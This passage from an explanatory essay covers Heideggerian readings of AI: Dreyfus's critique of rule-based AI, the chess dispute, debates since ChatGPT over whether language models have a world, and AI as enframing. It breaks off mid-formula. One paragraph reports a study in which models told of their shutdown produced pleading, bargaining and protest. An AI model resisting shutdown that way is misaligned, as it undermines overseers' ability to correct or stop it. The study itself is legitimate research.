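# Heideggerian readings of large language models and AI risk

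## Heidegger's ideas and their first use against AI, 1927 to 2017

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) developed two ideas that people now use to judge artificial intelligence. In the 1920s he argued that people understand things because they live in a world that matters to them. In the 1950s he argued that modern technology makes everything appear as a resource. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the first idea to criticise AI research from the 1960s onwards. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, philosophers and commentators have applied both ideas to large language models (neural networks that learn to predict text and are usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks) and to the debate over whether AI could destroy humanity. Heidegger joined the Nazi Party on 1 May 1933 and remained a member until the regime ended, and scholars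 still dispute what this means for his philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*.

### World, care and the hammer

*Being and Time* (1927) is about what it means for something to be. Heidegger starts from the human being, the one entity that already has some grasp of this, and calls it Dasein, an ordinary German word for existence. Unlike a stone, which has properties, Dasein has possibilities. It can live as a teacher, a parent or a monk, and it has to take up some of these possibilities and let others go. Its own existence is therefore an issue for it.

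Dasein is busy with things most of the time, and Heidegger's example is a hammer. Someone hammering does not first perceive a lump of iron on a stick and then assign it a use. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger wrote that "the less we just stare at the hammer-Thing" and the more we use it, the better we know it as what it is. He called this way of being readiness-to-hand. The hammer becomes present-at-hand, an object with properties, when it breaks or when someone steps back to examine it. To a carpenter, "too heavy" means wrong for this job. Heidegger wrote that the phrase loses its meaning once the carpenter looks at the hammer as a physical body with a weight, because nothing remains for it to be too heavy for (passage reprinted in the online collection For Work / Against Work).

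A hammer makes sense only together with nails, boards, the house being built and somebody's need for shelter. Heidegger called this web of purposes and relations the "world", by which he did not mean the sum of all objects. Care (*Sorge*) holds the web together. Care in this sense is the structure by which things matter to Dasein, and it has little to do with affection or worry. It has three parts: Dasein has a future that concerns it, starts from circumstances it did not choose, and is absorbed in whatever it is doing now. People take over much of what matters to them from others. They read, judge and enjoy themselves as "one" does, and Heidegger called this anonymous public the They (*das Man*).

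Heidegger held that the useful, significant thing comes first in the order of explanation and that the neutral object appears only when involvement lapses. This is the controversial part, because common sense suggests that neutral objects come first and that minds then add usefulness to them. If he was right, nobody can build up a meaningful world by starting with bare facts and attaching values to them.

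### Technology as a way of revealing

Heidegger later asked a similar question about a whole age, namely how things show up for people who live with modern technology. He thought the usual definition of technology, as a means to human ends, was correct but inadequate. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he called technology "a way of revealing" and used energy to explain how new technology differs from old. A windmill turns when the wind blows, but it does not extract energy from the air and store it. A power station on the Rhine dams the river and makes it a supplier of water pressure for turbines that feed a grid. To the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, Heidegger replied that perhaps it is, but only as something on call for tour groups that the holiday industry sends there.

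Heidegger calls whatever stands by, ready for further use, standing-reserve (*Bestand*). Enframing (*Gestell*, in everyday German a rack or frame) is his name for the essence of modern technology, the way of revealing in which everything appears as stock that can be ordered. Enframing is not a machine or a collection of machines, and on his account nobody invented it. People also appear as stock, and the philosopher Matthew Sanderson points out that Heidegger already cited talk of "human resources" as evidence. In *Martin Heidegger on Technology*, Sanderson takes the essay's danger to be that people will lose the ability to see things in any other way and will not notice the loss, rather than pollution, unemployment or war.

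In his Memorial Address of 1955, Heidegger described calculative thinking, the kind that goes with enframing, as planning, measuring and optimising toward given ends. To someone thinking this way, nature becomes "a gigantic gasoline station", a phrase that Sanderson quotes. Meditative thinking means asking what things mean, including the ends themselves. Heidegger considered calculation indispensable but feared that it would become the only thinking anyone recognised, a danger he ranked above the hydrogen bomb. He recommended releasement (*Gelassenheit*), which meant using technical things without letting them determine how we understand everything else.

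### Dreyfus's case against rule-based AI

Dreyfus (1929–2017) worked mainly with the early Heidegger, though he did not name him at first. In the summer of 1964 he studied the prospects of thinking machines at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reported that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had followed the same pattern of quick success on simple tasks, confident forecasts and then stagnation. The programs of the day applied explicit rules to symbols. He argued that they did well wherever a machine could check the possibilities one after another, which he called "counting out". People facing harder tasks, in his account, respond to cues at the edge of attention, see what is essential in a problem, and tolerate ambiguity until the situation settles it.

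One of Dreyfus's examples came from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A boy is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that the pen is a playpen because they know roughly how big boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel held that no imaginable program could work this out except by an ad hoc trick, since people know an in effect infinite number of facts. Language models now routinely resolve such sentences, so that forecast was wrong. Dreyfus added an example from horse racing. A bettor can usually rely on a horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner decides the race. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it excluded them in advance, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race.

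Dreyfus's report does not list Heidegger in its bibliography. It drew on Pascal, Wittgenstein and the phenomenologist Aron Gurwitsch. Brey (2001) describes how Dreyfus widened his use of phenomenology, the philosophical description of first-person experience, as his critique developed. By *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the argument had taken its Heideggerian form, which holds that the meaningful things people live among are the world itself, not a model of it inside the head.

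*Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) looked back on what this meant for AI research. Marvin Minsky, who directed AI research at MIT, expected that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus answered that recording a hammer's function as hammering only adds another bare fact, and leaves out the nails, the building work and the skill. The greater difficulty was working out which facts are relevant. When something changes, a program has to determine which of its stored facts need revision, which researchers call the frame problem. Minsky proposed "frames", descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list what normally matters in them. But to apply the right frame, the program must first recognise the situation, which requires another frame, and so on without end.

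Some researchers accepted the argument and tried to build what became known as Heideggerian AI. Rodney Brooks made robots that continually consulted their sensors instead of an internal map. Philip Agre wrote a program for a computer game in which the player encountered things as roles in an activity, such as something to kick, rather than as objects with properties. Dreyfus welcomed both projects but thought that neither had solved the frame problem, because Brooks's robots reacted only to fixed features of their surroundings and Agre had decided in advance what could be relevant. Dreyfus had more hope for the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had studied the sense of smell in rabbits. On Freeman's model, each meaningful encounter reshapes the whole pattern of activity in the rabbit's olfactory bulb, so that the next carrot registers directly as something to eat. The brain doesn't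 store a representation of a carrot or need a separate step to look up what is relevant.

Dreyfus concluded that even this would fall short of human intelligence. What people find significant depends on their needs, pleasures, pains, size, ways of moving and culture. A machine would need a model of a body and of motives very much like ours before it could learn to act intelligently in our world, and he gave that no chance.

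John Haugeland, an American philosopher who learned much from Dreyfus, wrote in his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language* that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". This is Heidegger's notion of care in plain English. Nothing is at stake for the computer, so nothing in a story or a conversation can matter to it.

How much of this applies to neural networks is less clear than Dreyfus's admirers sometimes suppose. His regress of frames is an argument against programs that use a list of explicit rules to determine what is relevant. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart themselves distinguished this rule-based approach from one that models the brain and learns from examples, which is the approach language models descend from.

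### The chess dispute

Dreyfus's critics usually say that chess proved him wrong. In a BBC interview a few weeks before Dreyfus died, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled him saying that computers would never play good chess because they lack intuition. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked the record and found it more complicated.

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that a particular chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice, in 35 moves, in October 1960. *Newsweek* gave a popular but false version of this in 1997, reporting that he had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Dreyfus did lose to an MIT program in 1967, to the delight of AI researchers. They were no gentler in the quarrel than he was. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a reply from MIT, accused him of reviving "the old game of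 generating curious arguments" about AI. In 1997, the day after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Dreyfus protested on television that he had said from the beginning that a computer could in principle play world-champion chess, since chess is a formal game.

The 1965 report bears him out on the principle. It grants that a digital computer can solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and chess qualifies. But the report also lists chess and go under "uncomputable games", meaning uncomputable in practice. Martin and Williams reconstruct the reasoning behind that label as a disjunctive argument, one that lists the possible routes and closes them off:

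1. If chess is computable in practice, a program must search every line of play, or use a mathematical shortcut, or use rules of thumb to narrow the search.
2. No machine can search every line.
3. Chess has no such shortcut.
4. No adequate rules of thumb are available.
5. So chess is not computable in practice.

The second premise is secure. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that there are at least 10<sup>120</sup> possible chess games, and that a machine examining a million variations a second would need 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

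Nim, a game that does have a shortcut, helps explain the third premise. Two players take turns removing matches from one of several rows, and whoever takes the last match wins. The shortcut is to write the number of matches in each row in binary and add up the columns without carrying. A player who always leaves a total of zero cannot lose. With rows of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the total is 010. Taking two matches from the first row leaves 1, 4 and 5 (001, 100 and 101), and the total is zero. Nimrod, a machine shown at the 1951 Festival of Britain, played this way without looking ahead. Nobody has found such a shortcut for chess, but Dreyfus gave no general proof that none exists.

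Dreyfus spent most of his effort on the fourth premise. Shannon had suggested that programs should follow up only the promising moves, as people do. But rules such as "put rooks on open files" hold only when other things are equal, and part of being an expert is knowing when to break them. Dreyfus quoted a player thinking aloud, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook". The rook stood out before the player began counting out moves, without a search through the pieces one by one. Dreyfus reasoned that if experts do not see the board by following rules, interviewing them will never yield the rules a program needs.

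Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions and narrowed its search, but it also stored 700,000 past grandmaster games. When a position on the board matched one in a stored game, the machine looked up which move the earlier player had made and how the game had ended. It also considered how often players had chosen the move, how strong they were and what annotators had thought of it, and gave well-supported moves a bonus. Sometimes it played such a move without searching. Martin and Williams find that the argument omits this possibility that a machine can draw on experts' individual moves without anyone first turning their skill into general rules. The games record the results of judgement that the players could not have spelled out. Martin and Williams see ChatGPT, with its store of human writing, as a later case of the same thing.

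The gap in the argument is real, but it does not fully explain Deep Blue's win in 1997. Much of the machine's strength came from search with pruning, which the fourth premise rules out and which worked far better than Dreyfus expected. His label "uncomputable" also conflates having no method that guarantees a win with having no method good enough to win. A rule of thumb with exceptions cannot guarantee a win, as the nim method does, but a program can beat Kasparov without a guarantee. Strong machine chess does not depend on human records either, since DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, learned the game by playing against itself. Dreyfus was right that he had never ruled out computer chess in principle, but his report was more pessimistic than his television defence suggested. In it he warned that a heuristic program that kept refining its evaluations would run into limits of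 principle as well as of practice.

### Failing at a task and succeeding without understanding

This history mixes predictions that a machine will fail at some task, such as translating the sentence about the pen or beating the chess champion, with claims that a machine may do the task without understanding what it is doing. In 1965 Dreyfus separated intelligent behaviour from the human way of processing information. He conceded that his case about human information processing did not show that computers could never behave intelligently "in their own way", but argued that they would not get far in practice because the hard tasks call for the human way. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without seeing the board as he did, which showed that winning at chess did not require the human way. This greatly weakened Dreyfus's pessimism about machines but left his description of human expertise intact.

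Claims about performance and claims about understanding need different evidence. A machine can refute a claim about performance by doing the task. No test score can refute a claim about understanding, so those who make one need to explain what understanding is and why its absence matters if the results are good. On Heidegger's account, to understand a hammer is to be at home in a world where building something matters to you. Dreyfus made both kinds of claim in 2007. He concluded that nothing is significant for a machine without needs like ours, and that such a machine could not learn to act intelligently among us. Someone who now gives up the second claim can still hold the first. Similarly, Haugeland said that computers don't give a damn to explain why programs could not cope with ordinary language, but his remark could still be true of a machine that copes very well.

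## Whether language models have a world: the debate since ChatGPT

A carpenter who says "the hammer is too heavy" means that it is wrong for the job. ChatGPT can usually work this out and will suggest a lighter hammer or a different grip. Philosophers who draw on Heidegger disagree about why. Some hold that a language model has no world. Others think it works with a world borrowed from the people who wrote its training text, and a few think it comes closer to having a world than its critics expected.

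A language model learns about hammers only from text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the errors. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "hammer" lies close to "mallet". A mechanism called attention then adapts each vector to the passage by comparing the tokens and mixing in information from those that match best. After a paragraph about hanging a picture, "too heavy" is likely to be followed by advice about a smaller hammer, while after a physics problem a figure in kilograms becomes more likely.

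Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, explain why language models can produce such humanlike text. People reuse phrases and typical sequences of words, and their writing preserves part of what they were using that language to do. When the researchers gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a survey question about strange experiences during the pandemic, it described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus. GPT-3 had no such experiences, but it could draw on the great deal that people have written about being anxious.

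### No world

*Dasein* literally means "being-there", and *Da* means "there" or "here". In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), the American philosopher Iain Thomson compares a language model to a paradoxical Dasein without a *Da*. It is quick and stores a great many facts, but it has no "here" from which anything could matter to it. He adds that there is at present nothing it is like to be a language model, any more than there is to be a chair. He sees a sign of this in chatbots making up facts instead of noticing that they do not know.

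Thomson considers an objection in the spirit of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Once its author has walked away, a note on a toolbox reading "the hammer is too heavy" has no "here", just like a model's sentence. He answers that the note once expressed somebody's world, whereas the model's sentence only imitates such expressions. The distinction is fair, but his argument conflates having experiences with having a world. An animal might feel pain without having projects in Heidegger's sense, so a discovery about machine consciousness would not settle whether machines have a world. The facts that models make up are also weak evidence that they lack one, since people fill gaps in their memory without noticing.

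Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, concedes far more to language models. He returns to the essay in which Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn. Haugeland wrote there that a reader has to do three things: interpret each sentence within a whole system of rules, use common sense, and follow a developing situation, as in a detective story where the plot determines which clues matter. One of his test sentences was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." ChatGPT correctly takes "it" to mean the raincoat and can explain why it makes little sense to read the bathtub as wet. Researchers have also conceded that language models beat the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test built on similarly ambiguous pronouns. Lemelin concludes that current models appear to meet all three of Haugeland's conditions.

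Lemelin still denies that the models understand. Haugeland had also required that a reader care about who he or she is, and Lemelin argues that this care transforms the reader's other abilities. What a model does with a text is therefore a different ability with similar results. He rejects what he calls the additive approach, which treats care as one more item on the list. His alternative is adapted from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argued that reason changes human perception throughout instead of being added to an animal version of it. Lemelin also connects the three abilities with the three parts of Heidegger's care. Fixed rules belong to the present, inherited common sense to the past and the anticipation of a plot to the future, and in a human life none of them exists without the others.

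Caring in this sense includes taking responsibility. Lemelin's example is a biologist who keeps to the standards of her field but also accepts that the whole framework might fail, and that she could lose her sense of who she is as a result. A carpenter can likewise misjudge a hammer, spoil the work and have to rethink how she does it. A language model can print the same words as the carpenter, but on this account it encounters no hammer and has no work to spoil.

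The obvious objection is that birds and aeroplanes fly by different means, yet nobody denies that aeroplanes fly. Lemelin raises this comparison himself and replies that the human and machine abilities are not equivalent in the first place, which mostly restates his conclusion. His conclusion depends instead on Heidegger's account of how things show up for us, and a reader who doubts that account has little reason to be persuaded.

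### Hallucination as a test of the no-world view

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, take a bigger risk, because they derive a fault in performance from the missing world. The fault is hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Attention relates tokens to other tokens. This resembles the web of relations that Heidegger called the world, and it explains why the models are so fluent.
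2. The model's web is "flat". For people, time, mood and care rule out some continuations in advance, but nothing of the kind shapes the model's web.
3. The model has to keep producing text, and training rewards complete answers.
4. So when a good answer depends on the missing structures, the model will sometimes produce something coherent and false.

A model asked how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, for example, may describe an influence because both names often appear near discussions of astronomy, even though it can give both men's dates when asked. The theory predicts that errors will cluster where an answer depends on the order of events, a mood, the use of a tool or a historical setting. Given our sentence, a model should sometimes suggest a sledgehammer to the carpenter.

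Ackermann and Emanuilov illustrate this with seven outputs from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Told that the flashlight was in the drawer and the batteries were on the shelf, GPT-4 put the flashlight on the shelf. In another output, a man who forgot his umbrella reached for sunscreen because the forecast called for heavy rain. These mistakes are striking, but the paper gives only one output for each prompt. It reports no error rates and no comparison with questions that involve none of these structures, so the examples cannot show that errors cluster around them.

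Ackermann and Emanuilov also ran an experiment in which they told each of twelve models that it would be shut down. They gave this notice alone, after a fictional history of reasoning, or with a reminder that the model had no self, goals or continuity. They ran ten trials per condition, and a program scored the replies for pleading, bargaining and protest. The fictional history raised the score in ten of the twelve models, and the reminder lowered it in most. They conclude that the models were echoing human talk about survival and had no wish to live. That may well be right, but anyone who thinks that a model continues the text it is given would predict the same result without drawing on Heidegger.

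The third step is the weakest. A model can write "I don't know" as easily as any other sentence, and people make confident errors even though they care. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves recommend training that rewards holding back. If such training works, the pressure to answer comes at least partly from the training and not from the lack of a world.

### A borrowed world

Martin and Williams look for the intelligence in the records that the machine uses. They describe Deep Blue's stored grandmaster games as a sediment of human intelligence and half-seriously call the collection an early "large language model" in chess notation. ChatGPT draws on a much larger body of records. They regard it as one part of an "extended-mind cyborg", a partnership in which people produce and select the writing, a machine navigates it, and someone asks the question. On this view, the machine needs no world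 of its own, because the phrase "too heavy" gets its sense from the carpenters who once wrote about their tools and from the person now holding one.

This explains the machine's competence without crediting it with an inner life or belittling what it does. It fits a chatbot better than an agent that works for hours while nobody reads its output, although even then somebody set the task. Denson takes a related position in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (2025), arguing that generative AI intervenes in the only world there is, which people already share, rather than creating a separate one.

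In *Violent Hermeneutics*, Heimann (2026) examines the borrowed language itself, drawing on Heidegger and the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who held that words take their meaning from other words. Both thought that much of language runs by itself, which Lacan called an automatism and Heidegger described as people mostly talking as the They talk. Heimann argues that a language model reproduces this automatic layer without a speaker. Attention adds something like metaphor in Lacan's sense, in which a word carries its old associations into new surroundings. Heimann gave a small model a pastiche of crime fiction containing the phrase "neon loneliness" and found that the model's vector for "neon" became more similar to the one for "loneliness".

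A few words in a prompt can greatly change how a language model responds. Heimann told ChatGPT to speak like Yoda, the *Star Wars* character with inverted grammar, and it did so while summarising a long academic paper. Telling a model that it is advising a joiner or marking physics homework would similarly change how it interprets "too heavy". Heimann concludes that the model has no inner world and only performs one when prompted. Later in the essay, however, he writes that the model does disclose a world and that the question is what kind. The two statements are compatible only if a world can exist without being a world for anyone, which Heidegger denied.

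The parallel with Heidegger is also looser than Heimann suggests. In *Being and Time* the hammer refers mainly to nails, boards and somebody's need for shelter, rather than to other words. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure proposed that a word's value lies in its relations to other words. In *Computation and its Connotations*, on the blog deontologistics, Pete Wolfendale recalls that Word2Vec, an early program for turning words into vectors, struck him as the clearest vindication of Saussure's approach so far. The success of word vectors therefore supports Saussure's rival theory of language at least as well as it supports Heidegger's.

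### Closer to a world than expected

Jianqiu Zhang's *Should We Fear Large Language Models?* (2024) was an early attempt to find Heidegger's world in the statistical relations between words. Zhang sorts these relations into two kinds. A link between "hammer" and driving nails corresponds to the ready-to-hand. Such links vary with context and hold only with some probability. A link between "hammer" and its physical parts corresponds to the present-at-hand. A broken hammer may become a paperweight and gain new links of use. Together these links make up verbal knowledge, which Zhang thinks language models possess in digital form.

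The scheme helps to explain why a model connects "too heavy" with the job being done and not only with the hammer's weight. But it is open to Dreyfus's old answer to Minsky, that a recorded function is just another fact about the hammer. Although the statistics are a far richer record than Minsky's list of facts would have been, they are still a record of other people's use.

Michael Millerman makes a bolder claim in *Being-in-the-World-Model*, an essay on his Millerman School Substack. He argues that many AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, have it almost exactly backwards when they consider language too narrow a basis for intelligence and put their hopes in "world models", systems that learn physics and causality and can predict how a scene will change. In his view, world models simulate things inside the world, whereas language articulates the background of meaning against which those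 things make sense. Heidegger's hammer illustrates the point. A physics simulation can calculate the effect of every gram of the hammer's weight, but the hammer is *too* heavy only in relation to a job someone is doing, and language models are trained on descriptions of a great many jobs.

Millerman concedes that the models mostly produce what Heidegger called idle talk (*Gerede*), in which people pass on what they have heard without having understood it. He also observes that the models' reasoning shifts when a prompt expresses stress or urgency, and asks whether this resembles mood, which Heidegger thought was part of all understanding. He offers no experiment, and a program that continues a text in the same style would respond to its tone whether or not it had moods. The comparison with idle talk is also problematic because, for Heidegger, people who talk idly still have a world, even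 if they talk about it carelessly.

Millerman relies on the later Heidegger, who called language "the house of Being". *Being and Time* is less helpful to him, because there understanding shows in what people do before anyone forms a sentence. A carpenter can show it by putting down a hammer and picking up a better one, without saying anything.

### What would count against each answer

A robot could in principle do what the silent carpenter does. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested this kind of ability in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), which gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Dreyfus had argued that a machine had no chance of learning to act intelligently among us without a model of a body and motives very much like ours. On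 his view a language model should have done much worse, though ten tasks in a simulation do not refute him.

Other predictions became outdated sooner. Zhang held in 2024 that the language models of the time could manage only "pseudo" rational reasoning and no genuine creative reasoning. Martin and Williams tried ChatGPT on formal proofs and found that deductive logic was not its greatest strength. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In the same month OpenAI proved how many steps the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, requires in the standard model of such calculations, as Andreas Maier (December 2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*. A computer has checked the proof. These results count heavily against low estimates of machine reasoning, but less against Dreyfus,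 who always allowed that computers could in principle solve formal problems. The examples of the raincoat and the robot are stronger evidence against him.

A falling rate of hallucination would not by itself refute Ackermann and Emanuilov, who attribute such improvements to "scaffolding", meaning search tools and further training that hide the flaw without removing it. This explanation alone would make their theory impossible to refute, but they also propose a fair test. They would take models without these additions and check whether the errors cluster where the theory predicts. If the errors were just as common elsewhere, the theory would be wrong.

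If a machine became competent in ordinary human affairs with hardly any human records to learn from, that would be evidence against the borrowed-world view. AlphaZero learned chess this way, but the rules of chess define winning, and a program can hardly find out what people care about by playing against itself. It would count against Millerman's ranking if systems trained on video and movement learned to tell useful from pointless actions with little help from language.

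None of this undermines Lemelin's argument, since he sees no sign of principled limits on what the models can produce. He argues that for a being that does not care, there is nothing to understand, however well it performs. Critics reply that a difference that never affects what a machine says or does explains nothing we can observe. Lemelin cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, among those who doubt that the distinction between real and fake understanding means much.

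The critics have a point, because Haugeland brought in care to explain a failure that has mostly disappeared. Lemelin does use care to explain one thing we can observe, which is the models' indifference to the consequences of their words. His example is a mother's lawsuit against a chatbot company over her son's suicide. But companies can train a model to respond to what is at stake. If a model did so reliably, Lemelin would have to drop this explanation or call the model's concern an imitation, and then the critics' question would arise again.

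Durt and colleagues think that the practical success of language models has made some older arguments obsolete, including Dreyfus's objection about relevance. They reply that, in practice, the models often do pick out the facts that matter. They trace the problem with these arguments to the assumption that humanlike language requires a humanlike mind. This assumption seemed harmless while machines talked badly, but anyone who keeps it now has to credit the machines with understanding. Durt and colleagues drop the assumption and still deny that the models understand, because they think patterns in human language are enough to explain the output. This is a better argument than saying that the models lack a world, because it also explains why they succeed.

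In his *New Statesman* essay *Hegel against the machines*, the philosopher Jensen Suther accepts Dreyfus's verdict but wants better reasons for it. He finds three criteria of intelligence in Dreyfus: a body, a situation in which some things belong and others do not, and needs. He argues that language models still fail to meet them because they have no bodily awareness and take their objectives from their programmers. But in Suther's view, Dreyfus separated the body we experience from the body that biologists study and could not explain how the two interact. He also thinks Dreyfus's claim that skill goes beyond rules leaves it unclear what makes a hammer stroke good or bad.

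Suther finds the answers in the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831). A living thing has a purpose of its own, which is to maintain itself and flourish as the kind of thing it is. A lion takes a gazelle as prey, whereas iron rusts without intending to. Human beings pursue their purposes through shared standards, which they can question and revise. So a hammer is too heavy because it tires a living arm and because the carpenter could justify the complaint to other carpenters. If only a living thing can be intelligent, building artificial intelligence requires building artificial life.

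Suther's criterion is easier to test than Heidegger's talk of world, because biologists can examine whether something maintains itself. But the premise that intelligence requires a life to maintain is harder to accept. Suther objects that language models get their aims from outside, but on Heidegger's account people also take over most of their aims from others. Suther's definition also implies that a system with no life to maintain would show no intelligence even if it proved famous theorems, which is a reason to doubt the definition.

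## AI and data as enframing: readings of 2025 and 2026

Heidegger's later work on technology shifts the question from whether a language model has a world to how things come to appear to the people who build and use it. Some readers of that work argue that AI extends enframing from rivers and forests to language, attention and thought. Their argument does not depend on how much the model understands.

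### Language and people as stock

Suppose a carpenter explained to a beginner on a web forum why his hammer was too heavy for the job he had to do. A company then trains a language model on her answer, along with billions of other passages. Her answer now contributes a little to whatever anyone asks the model for, whether a repair manual or an advertisement. In Heidegger's terms, it has become standing-reserve, like the dammed Rhine.

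In *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), Heman Shakeri, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, makes this claim about both language and pictures. The claim about pictures relies on a study by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Kamb and Ganguli found that a simple type of diffusion model makes new images by fitting together small patches of its training pictures. Each patch matches its neighbours, but the model doesn't ensure that the whole image is consistent, so it sometimes draws trousers with three legs. Images from models that also had attention layers were still close to the patchwork theory's predictions (a median r² of about 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

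Shakeri calls the patches a standing-reserve of image fragments. The description is apt because the model can use a patch wherever it fits. He also holds that more data and larger models will not, in principle, fix the fault, because the machine does not understand trousers as something for a body with two legs. That is a prediction about performance, so an image model that reliably got the legs right would be evidence against it.

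People can become stock too. In e-flux's *For a Planetary Thinking*, the philosopher Yuk Hui describes bicycle couriers who take their orders from an app. They risk death in traffic to avoid penalties based on their data, and they suffer more from damage to their bikes than to their bodies, because a damaged bike makes them miss their quotas. Hui calls this an instance of enframing. A recommendation system that maximises engagement, one of Shakeri's examples, similarly turns viewers' attention into stock.

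To be useful for training a language model, a passage only has to help predict other text, regardless of who wrote it or for whom. A dictionary also stores words for any later purpose, but people consult it to find out what a word means. Training therefore changes how someone can treat a piece of writing, though it does not follow that everyone now sees all writing this way.

### Thomson's history of enframing

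Thomson traces this way of seeing things back four centuries. On his reading of Heidegger, the essence of technology is an understanding of what it means for anything to be, and this understanding came before the machines. René Descartes divided the world into thinking subjects and the objects outside them, which have no value until a subject gives them value. Subjects then set out to master the objects. Immanuel Kant made the rational subject the basis of morality, politics and art. Friedrich Nietzsche, as Heidegger interpreted him, described everything as forces striving against other forces, with no purpose beyond continuing to strive.

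People who see everything as a resource to optimise eventually see themselves that way too. The subject who was supposed to master everything becomes a resource, and optimisation continues for its own sake. Thomson calls this drive to get the most for the least the "optimization imperative". He writes that Heidegger first recognised this change from subject to resource in Nazi eugenics, which treated human beings as something to breed and control. In a footnote, Thomson asks whether the quest for artificial intelligence is an attempt to create a subjectivity without a subject.

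The history is hard to test. Thomson concedes that establishing it in detail would take an entire history and philosophy of science, and that he can only sketch a few developments. Competition between companies would explain much of the same behaviour, since a company that optimises less than its rivals tends to lose customers. Thomson answers that capitalism is itself an expression of the technological understanding of being. This makes his account very general, but it also means that competition, the most obvious rival explanation, can never count against it.

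Thomson thinks people can use AI and still have a free relation to technology. As he reads Heidegger, the remedy is to experience things as richer in meaning than anyone can ever fully express. Michelangelo did this when he responded to what a particular block of marble offered him and brought out *David*. People have a free relation to technology when they use devices for this kind of discovery. Glasses and microscopes can already serve it, as can a composer's synthesiser. Thomson adds ChatGPT, for people who use it to explore and criticise our wildest technological ambitions.

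The difference between free and enframed use therefore lies in the user's attitude, as Thomson's example of cheating shows. A student who sees education as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work has every reason to let a chatbot write the essay. Thomson thinks the problem is "nipped in the bud" when students learn that education is about developing their own capacities. This is too hopeful, because a student who values learning may still use a chatbot when several essays are due at once.

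Thomson's larger worry comes from Dreyfus, who taught that the danger of computers was that we would become more like them. Thomson imagines stories written on demand that flatter readers by making them the main characters. These stories might be perhaps 70 percent as good as those of the best authors, and people might come to find that good enough. The 70 percent figure is a guess, and part of his evidence is two bad philosophy jokes by GPT-4. He extends the worry to self-driving cars, which he expects to remain far worse than the best human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports far fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. That benchmark does not represent the best drivers, but the result makes Thomson's prediction of "far worse" hard to believe.

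Thomson has a better argument that needs no such forecast. People grow by doing their best at something and feeling terrible when it goes badly. Someone who only orders stories to suit existing tastes misses out on this growth, even if the stories are excellent.

### Shakeri's mapping of the transformer

Thomson says little about how language models work internally. Shakeri looks for enframing in the mathematics of the transformer, the type of network these models use.

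A transformer begins with the tokens' vectors, which are points in a space with many dimensions. Shakeri compares this embedding space to what Heidegger called a clearing (*Lichtung*), the open area in which anything can show up. Because meaning shows up there as closeness between vectors, other ways of organising it, such as explicit logic or bodily experience, are still possible but strongly constrained. Engineers make a similar point when they discuss inductive bias, the assumptions built into a design before training.

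The next step is attention, which has this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK<sup>T</sup> / √d<sub>k</sub>) V

The model calculates a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, and Q, K and V collect these for all the tokens. To compare two tokens, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then divides the sum by the square root of d<sub>k</sub>, the number of entries in a key, to keep long vectors from producing extreme scores. Softmax converts the scores into weights, which the model uses to mix the values.

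Shakeri likens the attention mechanism to challenging-forth (*Herausfordern*), Heidegger's word for the way modern technology demands that nature supply what people want. On this reading, the query demands that other tokens become relevant. The comparison relies heavily on the word "query". If engineers had named the query and key vectors "left" and "right", the formula would give readers no reason to see a demand in it.

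A transformer runs many such comparisons side by side, each with its own learned standard of relevance. In a sentence about baseball, one might pick out the players' roles and another the link between a ground ball and a double play. Shakeri grants that this gives the model several ways of relating words, but he objects that it then merges the results into a single space where everything can be measured against everything else.

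He finds the clearest case of this in softmax. With a temperature T, which is normally 1, the weight of token i is:

w<sub>i</sub> = exp(s<sub>i</sub>/T) / [exp(s<sub>1</sub>/T) + exp(s<sub>2</sub>/T) + … + exp(s<sub>n</sub>/T)]

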